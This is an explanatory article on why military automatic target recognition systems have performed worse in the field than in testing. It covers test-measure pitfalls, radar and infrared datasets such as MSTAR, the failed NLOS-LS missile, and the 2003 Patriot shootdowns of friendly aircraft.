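# Military target recognition that performed worse in the field than in testing

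## How test results and field results are compared

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and classifies military targets in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. The targets are mostly vehicles, aircraft and ships, though some systems are designed to find people, buried mines or gun flashes. Armed forces use the software to point out targets to an operator or to help steer a weapon. Since the 1980s, a number of these systems have done worse in exercises or combat than their earlier tests led people to expect. It is hard to work out how much worse they did, and whether recognition caused the difference at all, because test teams and units at the front rarely count the same things.

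### What a recognition system does

Detection means finding a possible target in the sensor data and marking its location. Classification means assigning it a category. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the usual design, in which a first stage picks out anything that looks unusual against its surroundings and a second stage discards the false candidates and labels the rest. The labels are hierarchical, for example vehicle, tank and T-72 (a Soviet-designed tank), so a system can be right at one level and wrong at the next. Terms also vary between programs. In one US program, a person on foot counted as "identified" once the software had established that the person was carrying a large weapon rather than a farm tool or a piece of timber.

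Testers score tracking, in which the software follows an object from one image to the next, by different rules than detection. Many strike drones have a target lock, which tracks an object that a person or the software has selected in the camera image. A good detection score doesn't indicate how long the lock will hold once the target drives behind trees. Engineers call target recognition "aided" when a person decides what to do with the software's suggestions.

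Test and field results are hard to compare because targets and backgrounds vary so much. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a study of radar imagery from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, listed some of the ways in which the same tank can look different. Its appearance changes with the viewing angle, its turret turns, its hatches open, and its crew may add fuel drums and toolboxes or park it under netting at the edge of a wood. Backgrounds vary even more. Dudgeon considered the recognition problem generally solvable when the targets have known signatures and the background is statistically uniform, and much harder when targets vary and the scene is full of other man-made objects. No test covers more than a small fraction of these combinations, so test results depend heavily on which ones the testers chose.

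### The stages at which people measure it

The United States divides military testing into developmental and operational testing. According to the *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, developmental testing compares a system with its specification, while operational testing checks whether it does what its users need it to do. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions, meant to show whether typical military users could use the equipment effectively in combat. Contractors and the government run developmental testing together, while the government alone runs operational testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

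The next stages are exercises and combat, which are more realistic but leave evaluators knowing less about which targets were really there. In an exercise, troops train with the system, often against other troops playing the enemy, and the organisers usually know where the targets were. In combat, nobody has a list of the real targets, and if the software overlooks a tank, there may be no record of it. The share of real targets found is therefore often impossible to compute in a war, although it is the easiest thing to compute on a test range.

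Other military equipment can also perform worse in later stages of testing than in earlier ones. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how often equipment breaks down, includes a comparison of developmental and operational test results for 44 large US Army systems tested between 1995 and 2004. Estimates from developmental tests were often too optimistic. The Council's panel suggested four likely reasons: developmental tests use highly trained operators, leave out enemy countermeasures, follow a script that the operators often know, and replace some functions with simulation.

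In one example from the same work, a vehicle with a turret stood still during its developmental test, drew electricity from the base and had contractor technicians at the controls. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share was 60.4%. Reweighting the developmental results to match the expected pattern of use raised the share only to 23.9%, so most of the difference came from something that no reweighting of those results could recover. The figures are for breakdowns rather than recognition errors, so they do not carry over to ATR, though the four reasons plausibly do.

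Operational tests are also limited because, as the National Research Council pointed out, they are short, cover particular scenarios, and simulate the firing of offensive weapons. A system can pass one and still face new conditions in combat.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

The comparisons below mainly use three measures. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system finds; the literature also calls it recall or probability of detection. The false alarm rate is how often the system reports a target where there is none. Precision is the share of the system's reported targets that are real, which is what an operator notices when looking at a screen full of alerts. Test teams often quote the detection rate instead.

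Precision depends on a fourth quantity that is not a property of the software at all. This is the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system looks at. If D is the detection rate, F the false alarm rate per non-target object, and b the base rate, then

precision = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all objects that are targets and that the system reports. The denominator is that share plus the share of all objects that are not targets but that the system reports as targets.

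A hypothetical detector finds 90% of targets, raises false alarms on 1% of other objects, and scans 100,000 objects in two different places.

| | Half the objects are targets | One object in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 50,000 | 100 |
| Targets found (90%) | 45,000 | 90 |
| Other objects | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms (1%) | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | about 99% | about 8% |

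The detector is identical in both columns, but nearly every alert is correct in the first, while about eleven out of twelve are wrong in the second. For 99% of alerts to be correct in the second, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a thousandth of what it was. This matters because test sets tend to contain many targets, while most real countryside has no tanks. Collecting data is often the main cost of developing an ATR system, and a team that has paid for foreign tanks and their drivers will want them in the images.

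Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The detector's accuracy rises from 94.5% in the first place to 99% in the second, even though its precision falls sharply, because non-targets that it correctly ignores make up nearly all of its decisions there. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is coming, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

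A detection rate quoted alone is not much more informative, because a system that reports a target at every point in the image finds 100% of them. Most detectors give each candidate a score and report those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve, but the curve describes only the test set used to produce it, and the same threshold can give different rates on new data. A high score is reliable evidence of a target only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

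The false alarm rate is also hard to calculate. The worked example assumes that somebody can count the "other objects", but it is unclear what qualifies as an object in a picture of a hillside. Dudgeon noted that developers therefore often quote false alarms per unit of area or time. Converting between these figures requires further assumptions, and small choices change them. In video, a single rock can produce 30 false alarms a second or one, depending on the scoring rule. Very low rates are also hard to confirm. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require knowing the true contents of an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

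Scoring rules can also inflate the detection rate. Test teams may not count misses when targets are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. This is reasonable when checking whether a product meets its specification, but an enemy will hide as many vehicles as possible. Classification scores can be misleadingly high too, because they usually count only the objects that reached the classifier. If the first stage finds 60% of targets and the second labels 95% of those correctly, the manufacturer can accurately report a classification score of 95%, although the system found and correctly labeled only 57% of the targets.

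### Distribution shift

A fall in the base rate lowers precision without changing the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Other changes make those two rates worse. For example, developers might train and test an infrared detector on images taken at night, when a tank with a warm engine stands out against cold ground. By noon, the sun has made some of the rocks and parts of the road as warm as the tank. The detector now misses tanks that blend in and reports hot rocks as tanks. The software has not changed, and the test score was accurate for night images, but the test included no daytime images.

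Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. A change in base rate is strictly a shift too, but it is useful to treat it separately because the remedy is different. Because of distribution shift, *Definitions and Performance Measures* treats a probability of detection as a measurement from a controlled experiment. The figure predicts later performance only to the extent that the later data resemble the test data.

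The same chapter mentions mundane sources of shift, such as dead insects on the window in front of an infrared sensor and vibration of the aircraft that carries it. Shift can also be deliberate, since an enemy who learns what the software looks for will change tactics or put out decoys. The Department of Defense guidebook uses "drift" to mean the loss of performance when the environment, the mission or the enemy's behaviour changes, and it recommends continued monitoring with fresh data.

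Testers can look for some of this in advance. Many ATR evaluations include extended operating conditions, which are deliberately unlike the training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test data that developers never see and that includes examples unlike those used in training. Such data helps, but it can include only the unexpected conditions that someone thought of or could simulate.

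A complaint from the field about too many false reports could mean that the base rate has dropped or that the detector has started to mistake rocks for tanks. To tell which, someone has to go back to the imagery and count how many non-targets the system processed and how many of those it reported as targets.

### Why a missed strike need not be a recognition failure

With weapons there is yet another layer, because what outsiders can see is usually whether something blew up. For an attack drone to succeed, it has to launch, keep whatever communication it needs with its operator, get the target found, hold the lock and then hit. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, where each one means the chance of passing that step given that the earlier ones went well:

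success = launch × communication × finding the target × holding the lock × hitting

Missile engineers use the same kind of formula. One version in *Definitions and Performance Measures* multiplies the probability of a hit, the probability of detecting the target, the reliability of the missile and the reliability of the weapon.

In an invented example, 90 out of 100 drones launch properly, 60 of those keep their radio link, 54 of those find the target, 45 hold the lock and 36 hit. Recognition has worked nine times out of ten, yet almost two thirds of the drones have failed. If the enemy jams the radio more heavily, so that only 30 drones keep the link, and the later steps succeed at the same rates, hits drop from 36 to 18. An observer would see the hit rate halve, although the recognition software worked as well as before.

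The same numbers also give several correct hit rates, depending on which drones are counted. The 36 hits are 36% of the drones that a unit tried to launch, 40% of those that got into the air, and 80% of those that held a lock to the end. A manufacturer who counts only the drones that held a lock will therefore report a much higher rate than a soldier who counts every attempted launch. A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether failed launches count as attempts.

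Field results can also overstate how well the software works. A skilled pilot may hit the target by steering the drone by hand after the lock has failed, and if the unit logs only the result, the hit is counted as a success for the software.

### What a fair comparison needs

To say that a recognition system did worse in the field than in testing, and by how much, one needs four things.

Test and field results should come from the same software version. Developers often retrain their models, and a drone's small processor may run a compressed copy of the model that did well in the laboratory. In its manual, the Department of Defense asks testers to consider the effects of such compression and to track changes to data and models. Without that record, testers may not know whether a later result, better or worse, came from what is effectively a different product.

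Test and field results should also use the same measure. Subtracting a hit rate at the front from a detection rate on a test range doesn't show how much performance changed. Even two detection rates can differ in which targets they exclude, or in how precisely the software had to identify them.

Comparing test and field results requires a known test figure, rather than a general reputation for promise, and the conditions of the test. Dudgeon advised reporting classification results as counts so that readers can see how much data they are based on. Nine out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but the first has a far wider confidence interval, the range of true rates that are plausible given the result.

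Finally, calculating a hit rate in the field requires the number of attempts. Two hundred videos of successful strikes could come from 250 attempts, a hit rate of 80%, or from 2,500 attempts, a hit rate of 8%.

A case that lacks one of these can still be informative. If the test figure is missing, field reports can show that a system performed badly, but not that it performed worse than in testing. If the version changed, the comparison may help in judging a program as a whole, but is of little use for judging any particular piece of software. If both figures exist but measure different things, they can usually show only whether performance was better or worse in the field and suggest a plausible cause.

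Most public reports lack at least one of these. Armed forces often classify their results, and many published figures come from manufacturers, who have a product to sell and may have had a say in the test. Independent testing could help correct this, but the United States now has less oversight of it. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts at the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. The office had 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), a Breaking Defense article on the same audit. In August 2026, Terrill reported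 in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing.

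## Target recognition programs from the 1980s to the 2010s

Until the 2010s, most of the public evidence about automatic target recognition (ATR) came from laboratories. The US Army tested more than 75 systems between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, yet military use was still limited in 2011. The evidence from this period therefore mainly shows performance dropping between easy tests and harder ones. Some evidence comes from later stages of testing and use, namely the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and official findings on a guided missile and a minehunting system.

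### How the classical systems worked

The classical design is a chain of filters. Each stage handles less data than the one before it and does more computing on what is left. Lincoln Laboratory proposed the best-known version in 1993 for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed image of the ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls its three stages pre-screening, discrimination and classification.

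The prescreener has to go through the whole image, so it uses a cheap test. A common one compares the brightness *x* of each pixel with the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the pixels around it, and marks the pixel if

(*x* − *μ*) / *σ* > *k*

where the designer chooses *k*. Engineers call this a constant false alarm rate detector, because the share of background pixels that pass should stay the same in bright and dark scenes alike. Suppose that the background follows a bell curve and *k* is 3. About 0.13% of background pixels will then pass, which makes roughly 135 false candidates in an image of 100,000 pixels. That is a manageable number for the next stage. But the calculation assumes an even background, and at the edge of a village the neighbouring pixels are a mixture of grass, roofs and parked cars. Far more than 0.13% may pass there.

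The discriminator examines a small patch around each candidate and rejects those that look like natural clutter, such as a bush that reflects radar strongly. The classifier then compares the remaining candidates with stored examples of each target type and picks the best match. If the prescreener misses a tank, the later stages cannot recover it.

Infrared target recognition systems of the early 1980s identified objects by their silhouettes, according to *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming Systems* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997), a review of ten years of US Army research. The software drew a box around part of the image and checked whether something inside contrasted with its surroundings. It traced the object's edges, closed the gaps and filled in the outline to make a silhouette. Then it measured the silhouette, for example its perimeter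 or the ratio of its height to its length, and gave it the label of the training examples with the most similar measurements.

This procedure depends on a clean outline, but the target's signature (the pattern it produces in the sensor data) often doesn't provide one. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) points out that a tank can be hotter or colder than its background in a thermal image. When the two temperatures are close, the tank has almost no contrast and so no edges to trace. A bush in front of the hull changes the outline's perimeter, and a raised gun changes its height. These changes would cause a person little trouble, but they move the measurements away from those of the training examples.

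In radar images, echoes from neighbouring surfaces reinforce or cancel one another, which covers the picture with bright and dark spots known as speckle. Dudgeon explained that moving the radar by a few degrees hardly alters the shape of a tank but substantially rearranges the spots. Software that has memorised only the spots will fail to recognise the same tank from a slightly different direction.

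In the late 1980s designers began to replace silhouettes with templates, which are stored pictures of each target that the software adjusts for angle and distance before comparing them with the image. Later systems used models of the target's parts and how they fit together, so the software could still find a match when some parts were hidden. Both approaches worked better than silhouettes, but someone had to anticipate the states in which a target might appear and have a template or model ready for them.

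### The Army's tests at Fort Belvoir

Most of the figures in the 1997 review come from the Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, which had tested almost every target recognition processor that the Department of Defense had developed since the early 1980s. The laboratory used a 1:400 scale model landscape. Staff painted the miniature vehicles, rocks and trees by hand so that an ordinary television camera, with black and white reversed, would produce a picture resembling a thermal image. The model made tests repeatable, so the laboratory could test a system that arrived in 1992 on the same hillside as one from 1988.

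The silhouette-based systems did poorly even in testing. They detected at most 70% of targets in low clutter (everything in the scene that isn't a target), and did little better than guessing when they had to say whether a vehicle was a tank, an armoured personnel carrier or a truck. In 1984 and 1986, they raised so many false alarms that the testers had to use scenes with no clutter. Template-based systems later reached about 80% detection in low to medium clutter, still with a high false alarm rate.

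Clare Walters, who co-wrote the review, also showed the same images, with fairly mild clutter, to people and to a range of ATR systems. The label scores in the table count only vehicles that the person or system had detected.

| Average result | ATR systems | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct label, three vehicle types | 70.5% | 66.3% |
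| Correct label, eight vehicle types | 28.9% | 58.6% |

The machines matched people in the first and third rows, and a developer could have truthfully reported those results alone. In the other two rows, the machines raised 35 times as many false alarms as people, and when the number of possible vehicle types rose from three to eight, their labels were right less than a third of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The eight-type systems labelled the M60 tank correctly in 17% of cases and mistook it for the M163, a tracked anti-aircraft gun, in 19%. People got the M60 right 77% of the time. Multiplying the average detection rate by the average label score suggests that the machines found and correctly named about a fifth of the vehicles in the eight-type test, compared with two fifths for people.

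In the laboratory's tests, Ratches and colleagues ran eight of the systems at different signal-to-noise ratios, meaning the contrast between target and background divided by the sensor's random noise. Each system's detection rate held up reasonably well until the ratio fell to somewhere between seven and four, then dropped sharply. The drop was steepest for the systems with the fewest false alarms. Nobody could explain why such different algorithms all began to fail near the same ratio. Slightly different weather on two days could therefore produce very different results if the target's contrast put the ratio near that point.

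Heavier clutter lowered a system's highest achievable detection rate by up to 40% and had a very severe effect on false alarms. Testers had no way to measure clutter, so they relied on trained observers to rate each scene as low, medium or high. Attempts to replace the observers' judgement with a formula failed, partly because the difficulty depends on the target. In a thermal image of the American desert, cacti look like people, so soldiers are hard to find but trucks are easy. Without a measure of clutter, testers couldn't use the detection rate in one landscape to predict the rate in another.

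The review reports several experiments in which an ATR system performed statistically the same on real thermal images and on pictures of the model landscape with its painted miniature tanks. But those experiments matched the targets, distances and thermal conditions, which would not be matched in a war. The laboratory intended its scores for comparing systems and tracking progress over the years, not for estimating absolute performance. A score of 80% detection was therefore not meant to predict that a system would detect 80% of targets in the field.

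The early systems also failed in a way that the model landscape could not fully represent. Their performance fell significantly whenever targets or surroundings were outside their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. The review attributes this to designers choosing measurements by intuition about what would separate a tank from a rock, without analyzing the physics that formed the image.

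One encouraging result came from outside the laboratory, where Army researchers flew an infrared camera with a laser radar and a millimetre-wave radar and combined their data before the software made its decision. In desert imagery, adding a second sensor cut false alarms by almost a factor of ten compared with infrared alone, because a rock as warm as a tank rarely also has a tank's shape in a laser image. The 1997 review concluded that ATR was good enough to be useful in some scenes with low to medium clutter and few possible target types.

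### The verdict in 2011

Fourteen years later, James Ratches, one of the same authors, was less hopeful. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), written at the Army Research Laboratory, he judged the available performance "largely deficient compared to the requirements". He mainly discussed the hardest version of the problem, in which a sensor on the ground looks for targets on the ground.

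Ratches's first reason was that there were too many false alarms in medium or heavy clutter. An operator who keeps having to check empty bushes may switch the software off. Acting on a false alarm can be worse, because a tank that fires at a rock gives away its position. His second reason was the variability of targets, which camouflage and decoys made worse. He also noted that performance declined considerably more for recognition and identification than for detection.

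Some of the reasons Ratches gave concern how the research was organised. Realistic thermal images of military vehicles were classified, as were the details of the cameras that took them, so university laboratories with foreign students couldn't use them. Academic researchers therefore developed algorithms on images of civilian cars on American highways, and Ratches thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to extrapolate from those to a battlefield. A large unclassified set of images of military vehicles had become available only in the few years before he wrote. Even where the data existed, government evaluators and industrial developers regularly disagreed about whether a test set represented the conditions of use.

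He had also become more doubtful about simulation. Tests with computer-generated scenes had given detection rates close to those from real images but very different false alarm rates, probably because artificial backgrounds contain different confusing objects from real ones. The detection rate from a simulation can therefore look trustworthy while the false alarm rate, which determines whether soldiers will keep the system switched on, is wrong.

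The verdict compares performance with requirements, not with earlier test scores, and the requirements had risen. During the Cold War the Army wanted software that could find Soviet tanks advancing through Germany. By 2011 it also wanted to know whether a person in a city street had hostile intentions. A system could have improved since 1997 and still have fallen further behind the requirements. Ratches gave no current figures and said that his claim about unreliability was hard to substantiate without citing classified work. The verdict is the judgement of a well-placed insider, and readers can check his supporting reasons against the older data.

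He also found some successes. Recognizing targets was easier from aircraft than from ground vehicles, because objects look less alike from above and the known altitude helps the software work out how large a target should appear. Software that flags changes between two pictures of the same place had also had some success. Even imperfect suggestions could save time. In tests, people using ATR found targets in about a tenth of the time they needed alone, which is why the Army kept paying for the research.

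### MSTAR: the same tank from two degrees away

Radar research shows most clearly how much a test score depends on the choice of test images, because researchers have used a dataset called MSTAR for three decades. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a US collection of airborne radar images, first released in 1996, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Most researchers use a version with ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a bulldozer. The radar recorded each vehicle from all sides, at intervals of about one degree.

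Researchers distinguish between standard and extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions, developers train their software on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, 2020). A common version of the test uses the same individual vehicles in both sets, so the software only has to recognise each vehicle again from an angle two degrees lower. The T-72 with serial number 132, for instance, supplies 232 training images and 196 test images.

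Extended conditions take away some of this help. The most common tests are these:

| What changes | How the test works |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Training images at 17 degrees, test images at up to 30 or 45 degrees |
| Vehicle variant | Training on one BMP-2 and one T-72, testing on other vehicles of the same types |
| Noise | Artificial noise added to the test images |
| Concealment | Artificial covering of 10% to 50% |
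| Resolution | Test images as coarse as 70 centimetres |

Even these tests are fairly easy. The usual viewing-angle test uses only three vehicle types (a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun), so the software has fewer wrong answers to choose from than in the standard ten-type test. The noise and the covering are artificial. A real vehicle under a net and half behind a wall would also be a different variant seen from a new angle, combining all of these changes at once.

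Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, had criticised ATR evaluations for this practice of varying one factor at a time. If camouflage lowers a system's score by ten percentage points and an earth wall around the vehicle also lowers it by ten, testing each factor alone will not show whether the two together lower it by twenty or fifty. Higdon recommended testing combinations, or a well-planned subset if testing them all would be too expensive.

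Today's software has nearly solved MSTAR under standard conditions. Zhou and colleagues describe results on the dataset as approaching saturation, meaning that scores are now so high that they hardly distinguish a good method from a better one. Results on a popular radar dataset for finding ships are also approaching saturation. This is a large advance over the early infrared systems at Fort Belvoir, which could barely tell a tank from a truck, although radar and infrared images are too different for a direct comparison of scores.

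Deep learning has closed the gap for a familiar vehicle seen from almost the same angle, but only part of it under extended conditions, such as when the vehicle has been altered. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained under standard conditions still often do worse when the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor settings change. They suspect that the models rely on patterns that hold in one dataset but not in others.

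The remaining shortfall in the field is hard to express as a single number. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 versions of the extended MSTAR test in the literature and more than 17 of the standard one, so two papers that both report accuracy "under extended conditions" may have tested quite different things. Developers also know the test images in advance and can, knowingly or not, adjust their methods until the score improves. Nearly all these scores cover only the last stage of the recognition chain, because the MSTAR images that researchers use are small cut-outs with the vehicle in the middle.

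Newer datasets offer more variety. ATRNet-STAR, the largest vehicle dataset that Zhou and colleagues list, has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types, more than 13 times as many images as MSTAR.

### Learning the background

MSTAR's backgrounds are also so strongly correlated with the vehicles that, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, an algorithm can achieve high recognition rates even when the target is missing from the image. Presumably each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, which appears in both the training and test images. Some researchers now crop out the background before training their software, but they crop to different sizes and often leave some of it in.

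People who teach machine learning have long told a story about the same mistake. An army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network does perfectly on the test photographs but fails on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story's origin is obscure, and versions differ on details such as which photographs were sunny. No known test report or set of photographs confirms that the experiment happened as told, so it is safer to treat the story as a parable. The MSTAR images show the same problem, and anyone can examine them.

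The flaw is particularly hard to notice because images held back for the test may share the giveaway background, in which case the test score will be high too. Only pictures from another place would expose the problem, and those cost the most to collect.

### A missile that missed

The Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System (NLOS-LS) came closer to service than most ATR weapons of its time. It was a box of 15 guided missiles that the US Army planned to give its infantry brigades for use against tanks and other vehicles up to 40 kilometres away. A soldier could mark the target with a laser for the missile to follow, or send the missile to a set of GPS coordinates. The missile could also search for a target on its own, using an infrared seeker and recognition software. In a mixed mode, the laser guided the missile at first and the seeker then chose the exact point to hit.

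According to the manufacturer's account in Defense Daily, a trade publication, the seeker picked out a stationary T-72 from a group of other vehicles on the missile's third guided flight, and the missile hit it directly. The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, counted 8 successes in 13 flights in its fiscal year 2009 report, or 62%, when the Army would eventually need 85%. It said the program seemed to have fixed its early faults, but the schedule left little room for correcting new ones. The harder flights, with moving targets and a shot close to maximum range, were still to come.

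When soldiers first fired the missile, at White Sands in New Mexico in early 2010, four of the six shots missed. According to *NLOS Missile Not Very Precise* (2010), a Military.com article based on reporting by Defense News, the missed targets were a moving tank 20 kilometres away, a moving infantry vehicle at 10 kilometres, a stationary tank at 30 and a stationary truck at 35. Both missiles that hit used the laser instead of the infrared seeker.

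That April, David Duma, the test office's principal deputy director, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that missiles using the infrared seeker had hit 5 of 11 targets across the developmental flights and the soldiers' test. The Military.com article implies that all four misses at White Sands were infrared shots. If so, the seeker hit 5 of 7 targets in the developmental flights and none of 4 when soldiers fired.

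These samples are tiny. If the seeker had been equally good in both settings, there was a 1 in 22 chance that all five hits would fall among the seven developmental shots. The drop was therefore probably real, but the split doesn't show what caused it. *Details Emerge On Army's Failed NLOS-LS Missile* (2010), another Military.com article, attributed the missile's problems to the seeker. But the missile aimed at the truck landed 25 kilometres from it, too far for a mistake in recognising trucks to be a likely cause. Excluding that shot raises the 1 in 22 chance to 1 in 12. The missile aimed at the infantry vehicle missed by only 20 metres, which could mean that the seeker lost the vehicle or that the missile steered badly at the end. Army sources told Defense Media Network, a defence news site, that they knew the reason for two of the four misses and were still investigating the others.

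The launcher also had reliability problems unrelated to target recognition. In a 2009 soldiers' test, it averaged 259 hours between serious failures. In the 2010 firings, it averaged 12 hours, and the navigation system, which was running a new software version, caused six of the seven failures.

The Pentagon cancelled the program in May 2010 after the Army concluded that it was not cost-effective, DOT&E later reported. Each missile cost about $466,000. The cancellation left it unknown whether more work on the seeker would have closed the gap.

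### A minehunter with no limit on false alarms

The Navy's Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned craft that towed a sonar to look for mines, classified many harmless objects as possible mines during an operational assessment. DOT&E observed that the Navy's requirements set no limit on how many such errors the system could make per square mile. A commander who trusted these classifications might have kept ships out of safe water.

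The requirements set no limit on false classifications, so there was no promised figure against which to judge the sea trial. The test office thought that operator training, as well as the system itself, might have contributed to the false classifications.

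## How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Patriot did well against the Iraqi missiles it was there to stop.

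### How Patriot classified a radar track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in the back of a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the battery's computers work out the track's altitude, speed and trajectory. They use these to determine whether the object is an aircraft or a missile, what type of missile it might be and where it would land. The result appears on the screen as an icon.

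The battery also sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF). It has several modes. The two that mattered in Iraq were Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

Missiles have no transponder, so Patriot's software treated silence as one sign of a missile. The British summary of the Tornado inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes the criteria as a flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, which makes it a direct threat to the battery itself. The rule for recognising one was, in simplified form:

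anti-radiation missile = speed and flight path within set limits, and no IFF reply

People chose those limits and programmed them in. Patriot in 2003 ran on hand-written rules, not machine learning. The AI Incident Database lists the F/A-18 shootdown as an AI incident (*Incident 445*), which is correct only if AI includes such rules. The case belongs here because Patriot's software, like the other systems, classified objects from sensor data. Because of its limits, it also worked better in some conditions than others, as a trained model does, and could misclassify an aircraft even when the code had no errors. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) draws a similar parallel between the Tornado case and errors that a model can learn from its training data.

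In semi-automatic mode, Patriot could not fire until an operator authorised the shot, but in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's review of the shootdowns.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation on which semi-automatic mode would be step five and automatic mode step six. But if the crew is distracted or unsure, the system does not fire in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it does.

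A Patriot engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each step, and the Army kept relying on it afterwards. Crews could still halt an engagement or abort an interceptor in flight, but Hawley's main complaint was that the mode gave them few other ways to influence what the software did.

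### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles aimed at coalition troops. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

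The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, which their rules allowed, and the interceptor killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gave about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, gave less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals. The British board of inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was changing and the software would then have reclassified it. The crew could have waited that long if it had a minute, but hardly if it had less than ten seconds.

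The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF.

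The battery's Mode 4 IFF interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because of the poor link to headquarters. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, said the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported.

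This is the least well documented of the three incidents. The pilot knew that a ground radar was tracking the F-16 and, according to the Defense Science Board (2005) task force that reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery. It is unclear how long the pilot had to decide or how Patriot had classified the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the system on automatic. The Board's public summary does not include this detail, and the claim needs better support than one military news site.

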